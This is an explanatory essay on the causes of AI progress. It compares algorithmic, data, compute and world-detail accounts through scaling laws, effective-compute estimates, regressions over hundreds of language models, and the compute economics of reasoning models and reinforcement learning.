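# What Drives AI Progress: Algorithms, Data, Compute or the Detail of the World

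## What could drive AI progress, and how is it measured?

Artificial intelligence systems have become far more capable since the early 2010s, when researchers began to train large neural networks. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training adjusts these parameters until the program does its task well. Most research on why these systems improved concerns language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A language model first goes through pre-training, in which it learns to predict a large body of text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In post-training, developers train it further on instructions, on people's feedback and on tasks whose answers a computer can check.

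Nobody disputes that the models got better, but people disagree about the cause, and four accounts are in circulation.

Some people credit AI progress mainly to algorithmic insight, meaning new architectures, optimisers and training methods. Their standard example is the transformer, which replaced an older network design, the LSTM, in language modelling after 2017. If they are right, a group with good ideas but few chips could advance the field.

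Others attribute progress to better data. Developers used to train models on more or less whatever text they could find on the web. They now filter that text, choose the mix of data, and write or generate examples for the skills they want. Training on better examples can let a model reach a given score with less computation, even if the network is unchanged.

The compute account holds that known methods work better with more computation, and that the main change was in how much computation developers could afford. The shift in spending was large. *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (2025) reports that the revenue of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, equalled 3 per cent of total American investment in computer equipment in 2010 and 18 per cent in 2022.

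The last account explains AI progress by the amount of detail in the world rather than by any input to training. Acting well in the world may require knowing a vast number of particulars that no general rule predicts, so any mind has to learn them one by one. The economist Robin Hanson has defended this view. If it is right, no single brilliant idea can replace that learning, and compute and data matter because they allow a system to take in detail.

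### Past credit and future limits

Arguments about these accounts often confuse how much each factor contributed to past gains with what limits future progress. A factor that contributed little in the past may still become the limit. Suppose good text was free and plentiful for a decade, so nobody gained much of an edge from it. An accounting of that decade would give data a small share of the credit, but data could still limit progress once developers had used up the good text.

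*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists five inputs whose shortage could slow future progress: human researchers, compute for experiments, compute for running AI systems that help with the research, data, and compute for training. Whether one of them becomes a bottleneck depends on how well the others can substitute for it. For example, if AI agents can do some parts of research but lack the judgement for the rest, running more agents helps less and less while the number of human researchers stays the same. How much each input contributed to past growth is little guide to how well the others can replace it.

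### Compute, loss and benchmark scores

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that a developer spends on training a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, give the usual way to estimate it. As a token passes forward through the network, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, so a model with N parameters needs about 2N operations per token. Working backwards to find how each parameter should change costs about twice as much again, another 4N. That makes 6N per token, and for D tokens of training text:

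C ≈ 6 × N × D

In 2022, Google DeepMind trained Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, which took an estimated 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP. This estimate covers a single pre-training run and excludes post-training and the failed and exploratory runs that came before. Omitting post-training matters more now, because improvements increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after the initial training, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

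Compute measures what goes into training a model, while the most regular measure of the result is loss, the model's average error in predicting text. At each token, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the error is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the one that actually followed. A probability of one half gives an error of 0.69, and a probability of one in a hundred gives 4.6. An average of 2 means the model is about as uncertain as someone choosing among seven equally likely tokens. Loss changes smoothly as models grow, which makes it convenient for fitting curves, but its exact value depends on how the developer splits text into tokens, and it only indirectly reflects what users want.

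Benchmark scores are closer to practical use. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with known answers, and the score is usually the share a model gets right. Chinchilla, for example, scored 67.5 per cent on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice examination. Scores cannot rise above 100 per cent, so a benchmark stops being informative once models get good at it. Developers can also tune a model to a test without making it more useful elsewhere. To follow progress over longer periods, researchers use composite measures such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts results from many benchmarks on one scale. They also use the time horizon developed by the evaluation organisation METR, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a 50 per cent success rate.

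Even a composite index reflects choices about what to measure. Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, a collection of studies from the research institute that maintains the index, puts OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 166 points in September 2026 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. On software engineering alone, Claude Fable 5.1 leads with 167 points to GPT-6 Astra's 164. Capability therefore means what a model can do on a chosen measure, and a different measure can give a different history of progress.

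### The scaling law

A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates loss to compute, model size and amount of data. Kaplan and colleagues found that loss falls as a power law in each of these over several orders of magnitude. The version that most later work builds on comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, the paper that introduced Chinchilla. They trained over 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted:

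L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the irreducible loss, the error that even a perfect model would make because text is partly unpredictable. A/N^a is the penalty for using a finite model, and B/D^b is the penalty for training on a finite amount of text. The constants A and B set the size of the two penalties, and the exponents a and b set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow. "Reducible loss" means the sum of the two penalties.

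In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the original data points from the colours of dots in a published chart and refitted the formula. They found that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early. Its constants implied that a developer should use about 70 tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla's own developers had used 20. The corrected fit agrees with 20 and has E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, a = 0.3478 and b = 0.3658.

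The formula predicts a loss of about 1.97 for Chinchilla (1.817 + 0.081 + 0.075). Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model with a similar compute budget, had four times as many parameters (280 billion) but was trained on only 300 billion tokens. Its penalty for size is smaller than Chinchilla's (0.050 rather than 0.081), but its penalty for data is larger (0.132 rather than 0.075), so its predicted loss is higher, at about 2.00. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that developers should increase parameters and tokens in equal proportion.

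The exponents also show that progress through compute alone takes large increases in compute. If a developer always splits its compute in the best way, reducible loss is proportional to compute raised to the power of about −0.18. Ten times the compute removes about a third of the reducible loss, and halving that loss takes roughly fifty times the compute.

Researchers have not settled on the shape of the formula either. *Skaling* (2026) compares the standard Chinchilla form with a rival on several collections of training runs. On one full collection, the two fit almost equally well (R² of 0.995 and 0.998, where 1 is a perfect fit), but on a partial selection of those runs, the Chinchilla form drops to 0.954 while the rival stays at 0.995. This matters for any study that extrapolates from the Chinchilla form.

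### Effective compute

The practical importance of a difference in loss, such as 2.00 versus 1.97, is hard to judge, so researchers usually express improvements in terms of compute. An improvement's compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which it cuts the compute needed for the same performance. By the corrected formula, a developer who kept Gopher's ratio of tokens to parameters would need about 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP to match Chinchilla's predicted loss, twice what Chinchilla used. Chinchilla's ratio therefore has a compute-equivalent gain of about 2.

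Software progress is the fall over time in the training compute needed to reach a fixed capability, whatever the cause. Most papers call it "algorithmic progress", and most estimates put it at several-fold a year. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained from better software. Suppose a laboratory uses 4 times as much training compute as it did two years ago, and its new methods need only a third of the compute for any given result. The new model should then perform as well as one trained with the old methods on 4 × 3 = 12 times the compute used two years ago, so effective compute has grown 12-fold.

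The multiplication assumes that the factor of 3 is the same for small and large training runs. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) instead treat the gain as a function f(C), where the new method with compute C/f(C) matches the old method with compute C. The gain is scale-invariant if f is constant and scale-dependent if f changes with C. If it is scale-dependent, "3 times more efficient" is meaningful only for a stated size of run. Gains from separate improvements also need not multiply. When Gundlach and colleagues measured several changes one at a time, the product of the gains was 21.7, but the gain from all the changes together was 7.9.

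Distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model, is another poor fit for the concept. Epoch AI notes in *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) that distillation can make it possible to reach a given capability a second time with much less compute. But a developer whose best model took 10²⁵ FLOP cannot use distillation to train a better one with the same 10²⁵ FLOP, so the efficiency gain does not increase the effective budget at the frontier.

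### A residual under the name of progress

Nobody observes software progress directly. Researchers usually estimate how much capability rose, estimate how much of the rise the growth in compute would have produced by itself, and assign the rest to software. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) writes this out as an equation, which in words is:

growth in efficiency = (growth in capability ÷ ε) − growth in compute

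Here ε is the percentage rise in capability from one per cent more compute when methods stay the same, and the growth rates are logarithmic. Any error in the other three quantities carries over into the estimate of efficiency growth. If effective compute has grown 12-fold and an analyst believes that training compute grew 4-fold, the analyst will attribute a factor of 3 to software. If training compute actually grew 6-fold, which is easy to miss when companies keep the figure secret, the correct factor is 2. For METR's time horizon, the equation gives efficiency growth of about 3.5-fold a year, with a confidence interval of about 2-fold to 37-fold.

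Economists have used a similar quantity since the 1950s. They cannot count technology as they count hours worked or machines installed, so they take the growth of output, subtract what the growth of labour and capital accounts for, and call the remainder total factor productivity, or the Solow residual, after the economist Robert Solow. Suppose output grows by 3 per cent, capital by 3 per cent and labour by 1 per cent, and capital earns a third of national income and labour two thirds. Capital then accounts for 1 percentage point of growth and labour for about 0.67, which leaves about 1.33 for productivity. RAND, an American research organisation, rightly describes this remainder as both "unexplained" growth and the best available proxy for technological progress.

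*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) reports experiments on professional tasks in which newer models increased working speed by 0.083 on a logarithmic scale. Growth in training compute accounted for 0.048 of this gain. The paper labels the remaining 0.035 algorithmic progress, but this category also includes users learning to work with the tools, so it is broader than its name suggests.

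The residual also includes gains that don't come from better algorithms. Better training data lowers the compute needed for a given score, just as a better architecture does, and Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, state that their model cannot separate the two. With distillation, analysts normally count the new model's compute but not its teacher's, so part of the recorded efficiency gain comes from compute used earlier. Gains from tuning to benchmarks are included as well. And if an invention works better at larger scale, some of the growth credited to software happened only because developers used more compute. Epoch AI calls "algorithmic progress" a misnomer for reasons like these. A large residual is therefore much weaker evidence for the algorithmic account than the name suggests, and it is also compatible with the data account and partly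 with the compute account.

### Why the shares depend on the method

Even perfect measurements would not give a single correct way to divide the credit for AI progress, because the factors multiply. *Measuring the AI Economy* (2026) estimates that raw American compute capacity grew by over 200 per cent a year in 2024 and 2025, while AI output adjusted for quality grew by over 2000 per cent. Tripling the hardware does not by itself account for a 21-fold rise, but each improvement in software was also applied to three times as much hardware.

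In the 12-fold example, effective compute rises from 1 to 12, a gain of 11. If compute is counted first, it adds 3 (from 1 to 4) and software adds the other 8. If software is counted first, it adds 2 and compute adds 9. The shares differ only because of the order of counting. They change again if the gain is measured as a fall in reducible loss, with the exponent of −0.18 from above. Whichever factor is counted first then gets more credit, because each further increase in effective compute reduces loss by less.

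| Way of dividing the gain | Compute's share of the rise in effective compute | Compute's share of the fall in reducible loss |
|---|---|---|
| Compute counted first | 27% | 61% |
| Software counted first | 82% | 50% |
| Average of both orders | 55% | 56% |
| Logarithms | 56% | 56% |

The Shapley method, which comes from cooperative game theory, averages each factor's contribution over all possible orders. Logarithms remove the problem of order by turning the product into a sum, but they rely on the convention that each doubling counts the same, whether it came early and cheaply or late and at enormous cost. The two methods nearly agree in this small example, but they can differ. Using logarithms, Ho and colleagues put compute's share of the growth in effective compute since 2014 at slightly under two thirds. When they applied the Shapley method to predicted perplexity (the exponential of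 the loss), the share ranged from 60 to 95 per cent.

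## How much of the progress was bought with compute?

The modern argument that compute drives AI progress goes back to *The Bitter Lesson*, a short essay by the computer scientist Rich Sutton (2019). Sutton looked back over 70 years of AI research and concluded that general methods that exploit computation win in the end, by a large margin. Within a single research project, the available compute barely changes, so the obvious way to improve a program is to write human knowledge into it. Over a slightly longer period, computation becomes far cheaper, and a method that can use more of it overtakes the handcrafted one. Sutton recalled that most computer chess researchers had built on human understanding of the game, but the system that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive, deep search.

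Sutton did not claim that methods are unimportant. As Michael Nielsen notes in a commentary on the essay, the winners are particular methods, search and learning, and somebody had to invent versions of them that keep improving as compute grows. Sutton argues from historical cases and does not measure how much compute contributed. He also gives the falling cost of computation as the ultimate reason these methods win, but falling cost accounted for the smaller part of the growth in compute in the 2020s.

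### Where the extra compute came from

According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), training compute for frontier language models has grown about 5-fold a year since 2020, doubling roughly every five months. The largest training run known to Epoch AI, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, more than 800 times as much as Chinchilla.

Since 2023, the performance a dollar buys in AI chips has risen 49 per cent a year, while the cost of training runs has risen 3.5-fold a year. Together, these rates imply that compute grows 5.2-fold a year, close to the measured rate. On a logarithmic scale, cheaper chips account for about a quarter of that growth and higher spending for about three quarters, although the figures don't cover exactly the same years. At this rate of hardware improvement, a hundredfold increase in compute would take more than eleven years on a constant budget, compared with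 less than three at the actual growth rate.

Epoch AI estimates that since 2018 the number of chips in a frontier training run has grown 1.69-fold a year, the length of the run 1.53-fold and the speed of each chip 1.41-fold. On a logarithmic scale, more chips account for about 40 per cent of the growth in compute, longer runs for a third and faster chips for just over a quarter. More chips and longer runs both cost money, so this agrees well with the split by price.

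Longer training runs will soon stop adding to the growth in compute. Epoch AI argues that runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense, and expects frontier developers to reach that length around 2027. Run length has recently grown 1.4-fold a year. If it stopped growing and nothing else changed, annual growth in training compute would fall from 5-fold to about 3.6-fold. Developers could make up the difference with more chips, but the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing only 2.5-fold a year. Training compute can outgrow the supply of chips for a while because the leading laboratories still use a minority of that supply. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together accounted for 20 to 30 per cent of the world's AI compute in 2025. The laboratories are also still spending more. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute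 and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023.

### More compute usually means more data

Developers rarely increase compute alone. A developer with 100 times the compute has to use it to train a larger model, train on more text, or both. If parameters and tokens grow in equal proportion, in line with the Chinchilla results, 100 times the compute means 10 times the parameters and 10 times the tokens.

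Under the corrected Chinchilla formula, the gain from extra compute depends on how much text is available. Using 100 times Chinchilla's compute, balanced between a larger model and more text, would remove about 56 per cent of its reducible loss. Using it all for a larger model trained on the same text would remove about 41 per cent. Even an infinitely large model trained on that text would retain all the loss due to limited data, which is nearly half of Chinchilla's reducible loss.

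Training text grew faster than the balanced split implies. Epoch AI finds that language models' datasets grow 3.7-fold a year, while compute grows 5-fold, which under a balanced split would require only about 2.2-fold growth in text. In Epoch's data, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B of 2024 used about 120 times the compute of OpenAI's GPT-3 of 2020 and 43 times the text, but only 2.3 times the parameters. GPT-3 was trained on only about two tokens per parameter, so part of the growth in text corrected an earlier imbalance.

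The measure of compute already includes the quantity of data, so a statement such as "compute explains most of the gain" normally includes the contribution of more text. Separating the compute account from the data account requires asking about the quality of the data.

### Evidence from 809 models

The most direct recent test of the compute account comes from Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, who collected 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. For each they had an estimate of training compute and a score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of broad knowledge, which they corrected for random guessing. They then fitted this equation, where y is the score as a fraction:

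ln(y / (1 − y)) = constant + β × log₁₀(compute) + period effect + developer effect + remainder

The left-hand side is the log-odds of a correct answer, which stretches the scale near 0 and 100 per cent, where scores move slowly. The period effect captures what all developers gained over time at a given level of compute. The developer effect captures what one company does better than others, whether through private methods, better data or access to strong teacher models. The remainder captures whatever is specific to a single model.

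The estimate of β is 0.79, which means that a model scoring 30 per cent should reach about 49 per cent with ten times the compute. The period effects imply that shared progress made training 7.5 times more efficient between the first and last parts of the sample. Differences between developers can be larger. Microsoft's models used compute about 60 times more efficiently than those of small developers, while the figure for DeepSeek's models was 2.3.

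At the frontier, however, these factors look small beside the growth in compute. Mertens and colleagues compared the best model of the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, with the best of the last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The score rose from 30.2 to 84.6 per cent while training compute, on their figures, rose about 5,000-fold. They attribute 77 per cent of the earlier model's performance and 88 per cent of the later one's to compute. They base their headline claim, that compute explains 80 to 90 per cent of performance differences at the frontier, on these shares. Ho and colleagues had also found that compute mattered more than algorithms over the previous decade.

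Across all 809 models, compute explains only 32 per cent of the variation in scores, and 47 per cent is specific to individual models. This is consistent with the frontier comparison, because a factor's share depends on how much it varies in the sample. The two frontier models differ in compute by a factor of thousands, while many of the others are modified versions of the same base model, with nearly identical compute and very different scores.

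Efficiency matters much more away from the frontier. Among major developers, the compute needed to reach a score of about 15 per cent fell 50-fold, with private and shared advances contributing roughly equally. With small developers included, the compute needed fell about 8,000-fold. Some of this may reflect distillation, since the count leaves out the teacher model's compute.

The 80 to 90 per cent estimate depends partly on uncertain compute figures. Mertens and colleagues list GPT-4.5 at 10²⁷·⁶ FLOP, about eight times Epoch AI's figure for Grok 4, the largest training run Epoch knows of. OpenAI has not published the number, and Mertens and colleagues acknowledge that some of their compute figures for leading proprietary models are estimates. If the true figure is lower, compute contributed less to progress, and GPT-4.5 was not as inefficient as their results suggest.

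The value of β matters even more. The 0.79 comes from the whole sample, which is mostly open models of modest size. In the paper's fit to the 61 larger models from major developers, β fell to 0.47. The table gives the share of the rise in log-odds from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 that compute accounts for under each assumption.

| GPT-4.5's training compute | β from all models (0.79) | β from larger models of major developers (0.47) |
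|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷·⁶ FLOP, as in the study | 115% | 68% |
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, equal to Grok 4 | 87% | 51% |

A share above 100 per cent means that compute alone predicts a larger rise than actually occurred. The lower row is approximate, because a different figure for GPT-4.5 would also change β a little. Compute accounts for at least half of the gain in every cell, so the main conclusion holds, but "half to nearly all" fits the evidence better than 80 to 90 per cent. In the fit to larger models, the period effect is also equivalent to multiplying compute by about 50 rather than 7.5, though the margin of error is wide.

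### What such a regression can show about causes

A regression describes how scores and compute vary together among models that companies chose to train and release. Companies give the largest compute budgets to the designs that did best in small trials, and the richest companies can also hire the best researchers and pay for the best data. The developer effects remove any advantage that a company had throughout the period. But if a company took more care over its largest models than over its small ones, the benefit of that care would appear as a benefit of compute.

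The equation also assumes that every efficiency gain helps equally at every scale, so if a method helps large models more than small ones, part of its contribution is counted as compute. Mertens and colleagues tested whether β changed over time and found no significant difference, but the gap between 0.79 and 0.47 suggests that β varies with size or with the kind of developer.

Training the same design with different amounts of compute gives better evidence of causation. The Chinchilla team did this with over 400 models, and the results leave little doubt that more compute lowers loss when the method stays the same. The regression gives a rough idea of how much this mattered among real products. It cannot show what 2025's compute would have achieved with 2022's methods and data, because nobody trained such a model.

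The sample also leaves out ten reasoning models, including OpenAI's o1, because the study had no data on the compute they use while answering. With these models included, frontier progress depended less on training compute, although compute remained the largest factor.

### A better model from less training compute

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, is the clearest exception to the rule that better models take more compute. Each earlier generation of GPT used about 100 times the training compute of the one before. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* points out that GPT-5 would have needed around 10²⁷ FLOP to continue that pattern. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that it probably used less than its immediate predecessor, GPT-4.5, even though it did better on many useful tasks, such as coding and search.

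Epoch AI attributes this to a shift in where extra compute helped most, from pre-training to post-training. Until 2024, developers typically spent about 100 times as much compute on pre-training as on post-training. New post-training techniques then let them cut pre-training compute roughly tenfold and keep the same performance. In Epoch AI's illustration, a developer who would have spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could get the same result with $20 million and $2 million. OpenAI could in principle have applied the new techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have taken more experiments, more post-training data and more time than competition allowed.

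GPT-5 was an extreme case of a wider pattern. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models used less than three times GPT-4's training compute, while the compute of the largest runs kept growing 5-fold a year. The models trained with the most compute were often not the best. Meanwhile, Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* reports that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. Growth in the compute used for final training runs can't explain this acceleration, because that growth was slowing among the best models.

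Pre-training seems to have kept working. Meta released eight Llama 3 models of very different sizes within eight months, so they differ in compute much more than in method. The newsletter writer tmychow, in *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, used these models to estimate how much a tenfold increase in pre-training compute should improve a model, and found that GPT-4.5 improved on GPT-4 by at least that much. This is one informal extrapolation, but it fits Epoch AI's explanation that pre-training still gave its usual return while post-training temporarily gave a better one.

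The comparison also covers only the final training run. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024 and $9 billion in 2025, including experiments. It expects that GPT-4.5's final run cost somewhat less than $500 million. GPT-5 therefore probably took more total compute to develop than GPT-4.5. GPT-5 is strong evidence against the claim that a model's capability follows the compute used in its own training run, but much weaker evidence against the claim that progress depends on a company's access to compute.

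### Reasoning models and the compute behind each answer

These techniques produced reasoning models, which write a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, was the first. Developers train these models with reinforcement learning. The model attempts many problems, and training strengthens whatever it did in the successful attempts. Developers can use more compute for this training, or let the finished model write a longer chain for each question.

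In August 2025, Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimated the gain in terms of compute in Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*. They fitted an S-shaped curve relating benchmark scores to pre-training compute for OpenAI's non-reasoning models. From the curve, they estimated how much pre-training compute a non-reasoning model would have needed to match o1's score, and divided that by the compute of GPT-4o, the model o1 was probably built on. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the ratio was about 9. Other tests and pairs of models gave ratios from 1 to 100, with a central estimate of about 10. The reasoning models had most likely taken less than 20 per cent more training compute than the models they were built on.

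Ho and Berg attributed about half of this gain to the training and half to the longer answers. They could separate the two because Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet can answer with or without extended reasoning, so they compared both versions with the earlier Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If the two effects multiply, a tenfold gain is roughly a threefold gain from each. If the whole gain were credited to algorithms, it would strongly support the algorithmic account and might be larger than the gain from the transformer on these benchmarks.

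The part of the progress that comes from longer answers requires compute every time somebody uses the model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor even without extended reasoning, and 10 to 20 times as many again with it. If we count only training compute, this looks like an improvement in software that took no extra compute. Evidence on what users pay supports the same point. *The Price of Progress* (2025), a study of what it costs to run benchmarks, found that much of the recent progress on advanced benchmarks was possible only with more expensive models, even though the price of any fixed level of performance fell 5-fold to 10-fold a year.

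The estimate of 10 is rough for other reasons too. Ho and Berg had few data points and had to guess which ordinary model each reasoning model was built on. Their curve also does not account for improvements in pre-training between models, so it probably understates the gain from reasoning. The gain also varied between benchmarks. About a tenth of those they examined showed essentially no improvement, and a test of creative writing and one of guessing where a photograph was taken showed very little. Scores in mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, improved a great deal.

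Reasoning models are hard to credit to either algorithms or compute alone. Working out how to train them was an algorithmic insight by any definition, and it gave developers two productive new ways to use compute, reinforcement learning and long chains of attempted steps. This is close to what Sutton predicted, since the first is a form of learning and the second is much like search.

### Separate curves for base models and reasoning

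If most of the recent improvement came from reasoning, progress could slow once that technique matures. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, turned this idea into a model of METR's time horizon:

time horizon = γ₁ × base ability × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning ability)

For models without reasoning, the reasoning term is zero. In their preferred version, base ability and reasoning ability each follow an S-curve over time, growing rapidly and then levelling off. Because the two multiply, a new technology that starts growing rapidly as an old one levels off can keep the total growing roughly exponentially. They fitted the model to 15 leading systems, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max. In the fit, base ability passed the midpoint of its curve in November 2024, shortly after o1 appeared, and reasoning ability reaches its midpoint in June 2026. Without another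 breakthrough, the model predicts a plateau soon afterwards.

The dates depend heavily on the assumed shape of the curve. With so few systems, many curves fit the past about equally well, and Ge and colleagues present theirs as a plausible alternative to exponential growth, not a firm forecast. Their model fits the time horizons more closely than METR's exponential does, but it has more parameters, and METR fitted its curve to the logarithm of the time horizon. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the comparison unfair.

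A more basic limitation for the question of what drives progress is that the fit's only inputs are each system's release date and whether it uses reasoning. The paper suggests that base ability levelled out because further scaling became too expensive, but the fit does not test this. We would expect the base curve to slow if the returns to compute had fallen, but also if developers had stopped increasing pre-training compute in their best models. The GPT-4.5 comparison favours the second explanation.

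Later results give some support to the separation but not yet to the plateau. Since September 2024, the frontier of the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. In November 2026, Epoch AI still described the frontier's rise as linear. But the index and the time horizon use different scales, so steady growth in the index doesn't rule out a slowdown in the time horizon.

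### How much compute goes into reinforcement learning?

Post-training started from such a small base that developers could increase it quickly without much effect on their total budget. One estimate cited by Epoch AI is that they can increase the compute for reasoning training tenfold every four months. If reasoning training starts at 1 per cent of pre-training compute, it equals pre-training in eight months. After that, tripling the compute for reasoning training at least doubles the compute for the whole training run.

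Evidence from 2026 on how far this has gone is thin. *RL environments and RL for science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026), an industry analysis, reported in January that major gains were coming from more reinforcement learning compute and that laboratories were intensely focused on scaling it. The most concrete claim comes from *Post-Training Is the Moat* (Digital Applied, 2026), a consultancy's blog post. It reports that the software company Cursor disclosed using more compute on reinforcement learning for its coding model Composer 1.5 than had gone into pre-training the base model. The post's headline extends this claim to frontier laboratories in general, which one specialised coding model can't establish.

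Small-scale research suggests that the best split of compute between pre-training and reinforcement learning depends on the budget. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) describes experiments that divided a fixed amount of compute between the two stages. For a model with only 20 million parameters, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5 to 32 per cent as the budget grew. A weak model gains little from practising problems it can hardly ever solve, so pre-training has to come first. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) models the question theoretically. In its model, pre-training always receives the largest share, and the share of reinforcement learning first rises with the budget and then falls. Neither result can safely be applied to models thousands of times larger, but both are evidence against the idea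 that reinforcement learning should replace pre-training as the main use of compute.

Counting FLOP also understates the cost of reinforcement learning, because the model has to generate its own attempts, which uses less of the chips' capacity than pre-training does. In its cost estimates, Epoch AI assumes that developers achieve 15 to 35 per cent of a chip's peak speed in pre-training and 5 to 20 per cent in reinforcement learning. At the midpoints of these ranges, the same number of operations takes twice as long in reinforcement learning on the same chips.

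A more serious worry is that reinforcement learning may teach a model very little for the compute it uses. In pre-training, a model learns from every token of text, but in reinforcement learning on a hard task, it may write a million tokens and then receive only a signal of whether it succeeded, which is at most one bit of information. On this reasoning, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimates that reinforcement learning yields about a millionth as much information per FLOP as pre-training. The essay *How well does RL scale* adds that most of the benefit comes from making longer chains of thought useful, and that the improvement at a fixed answer length is too small to drive AI progress. If so, further gains will depend more on the compute used when running the model.

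The information argument is weaker than the factor of a million suggests. One bit about whether a long piece of work succeeded can be more useful than many bits about which word comes next, and Ho and Berg's tenfold gain came from a small addition to training compute. But that was the first increase, which required the least compute. Once reinforcement learning uses a large share of training compute, developers can no longer expand it by reallocating a few per cent. For this reason, Epoch AI expected that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5, unless a shortage of good pre-training text or suitable reinforcement learning tasks prevented it.

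## How do studies separate algorithms from compute?

The cleanest way to separate better software from faster hardware is to run new software on old hardware and old software on new hardware. Fichte, Hecher and Szeider did this in 2020 with SAT solvers, programs that look for a way to make a logical formula true, according to Ho and colleagues. They ran solvers from 2019 on hardware from around 1999, and solvers from the early 2000s on hardware from 2019. The two combinations solved a similar number of problems, so better software improved SAT solving about as much as better hardware did over those two decades.

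Nobody has run a controlled experiment to separate algorithms from compute in frontier language models. It would mean training a 2018 design with 2025 compute, which would cost an enormous amount and produce a model with little practical use. Smaller experiments can switch individual improvements on and off, but most estimates of software progress are observational. Researchers collect models that developers trained for other purposes, record the date, compute and performance of each, and try to estimate how much of the improvement came from software and how much from compute. This is hard because newer models nearly always have both better software and more compute.

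### Matching an old result with less compute

Katja Grace made an early attempt at such a comparison in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013), a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). She looked at areas such as SAT solving, chess and the factoring of large numbers, and found that the gains from better algorithms were roughly 50 to 100 per cent as large as those from better hardware.

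The first well-known figure for neural networks comes from *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020). Hernandez and Brown took the performance of AlexNet, the best image classifier of 2012, as a fixed target. They re-implemented popular open-source models from later years and measured how much training compute each needed to match AlexNet's performance. By 2019, the compute required had fallen 44-fold, or about 1.7-fold a year, which means it halved roughly every 15 months.

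The method is simple and fairly robust. It counts operations, so faster chips don't affect the result, and it needs no theory of how performance depends on compute. But it measures how little compute developers needed to reproduce a seven-year-old result, not how much the methods of 2019 improved the best models of 2019, which used far more compute than AlexNet.

Erdil and Besiroglu's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* (2022) used a statistical model fitted to about a hundred image classifiers instead of a fixed target. It estimated that better algorithms had the same effect as doubling compute every nine months, with a 95 per cent interval of 4 to 25 months, which includes the slower rate from the AlexNet comparison. It attributed roughly 45 per cent of the progress in image classification to compute, 45 per cent to algorithms and 10 per cent to larger datasets.

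### A scaling law with a date in it

Ho and colleagues applied the statistical approach to language models, and their paper became the standard reference for the rate of software progress. They gathered over 400 models from about 200 papers and tested 25 models themselves. They had the data they needed for 231 of them: publication date, number of parameters, amount of training text, and perplexity on one of three standard text collections (two drawn from Wikipedia, plus the Penn Treebank). The models date from 2012 to 2023.

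They started from the Chinchilla formula and let both of its penalties shrink over time:

L = (A/N^a) × e^(−p × t) + (B/D^b) × e^(−q × t)

As before, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The new variable t is the model's publication date, in years. The constants p and q measure how fast each penalty shrinks over time when model and dataset size stay fixed. The preferred version leaves out the irreducible loss E because the data were too noisy to estimate it.

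The central estimates are a = 0.068, p = 0.004, b = 0.040 and q = 0.036. One year of better software reduces the data penalty by about 3.5 per cent. With unchanged software, a developer would need about 2.5 times as much text for the same reduction, because q/b = 0.90 and e^0.90 ≈ 2.5. The same calculation for parameters gives p/a = 0.06, a gain of only 6 per cent a year. Compute is proportional to N × D, so the two rates add up to 0.96, and the compute needed for a given loss falls about 2.6-fold a year, halving in a little under nine months. The paper's median halving time, from many refits on resampled data, is 8.4 months.

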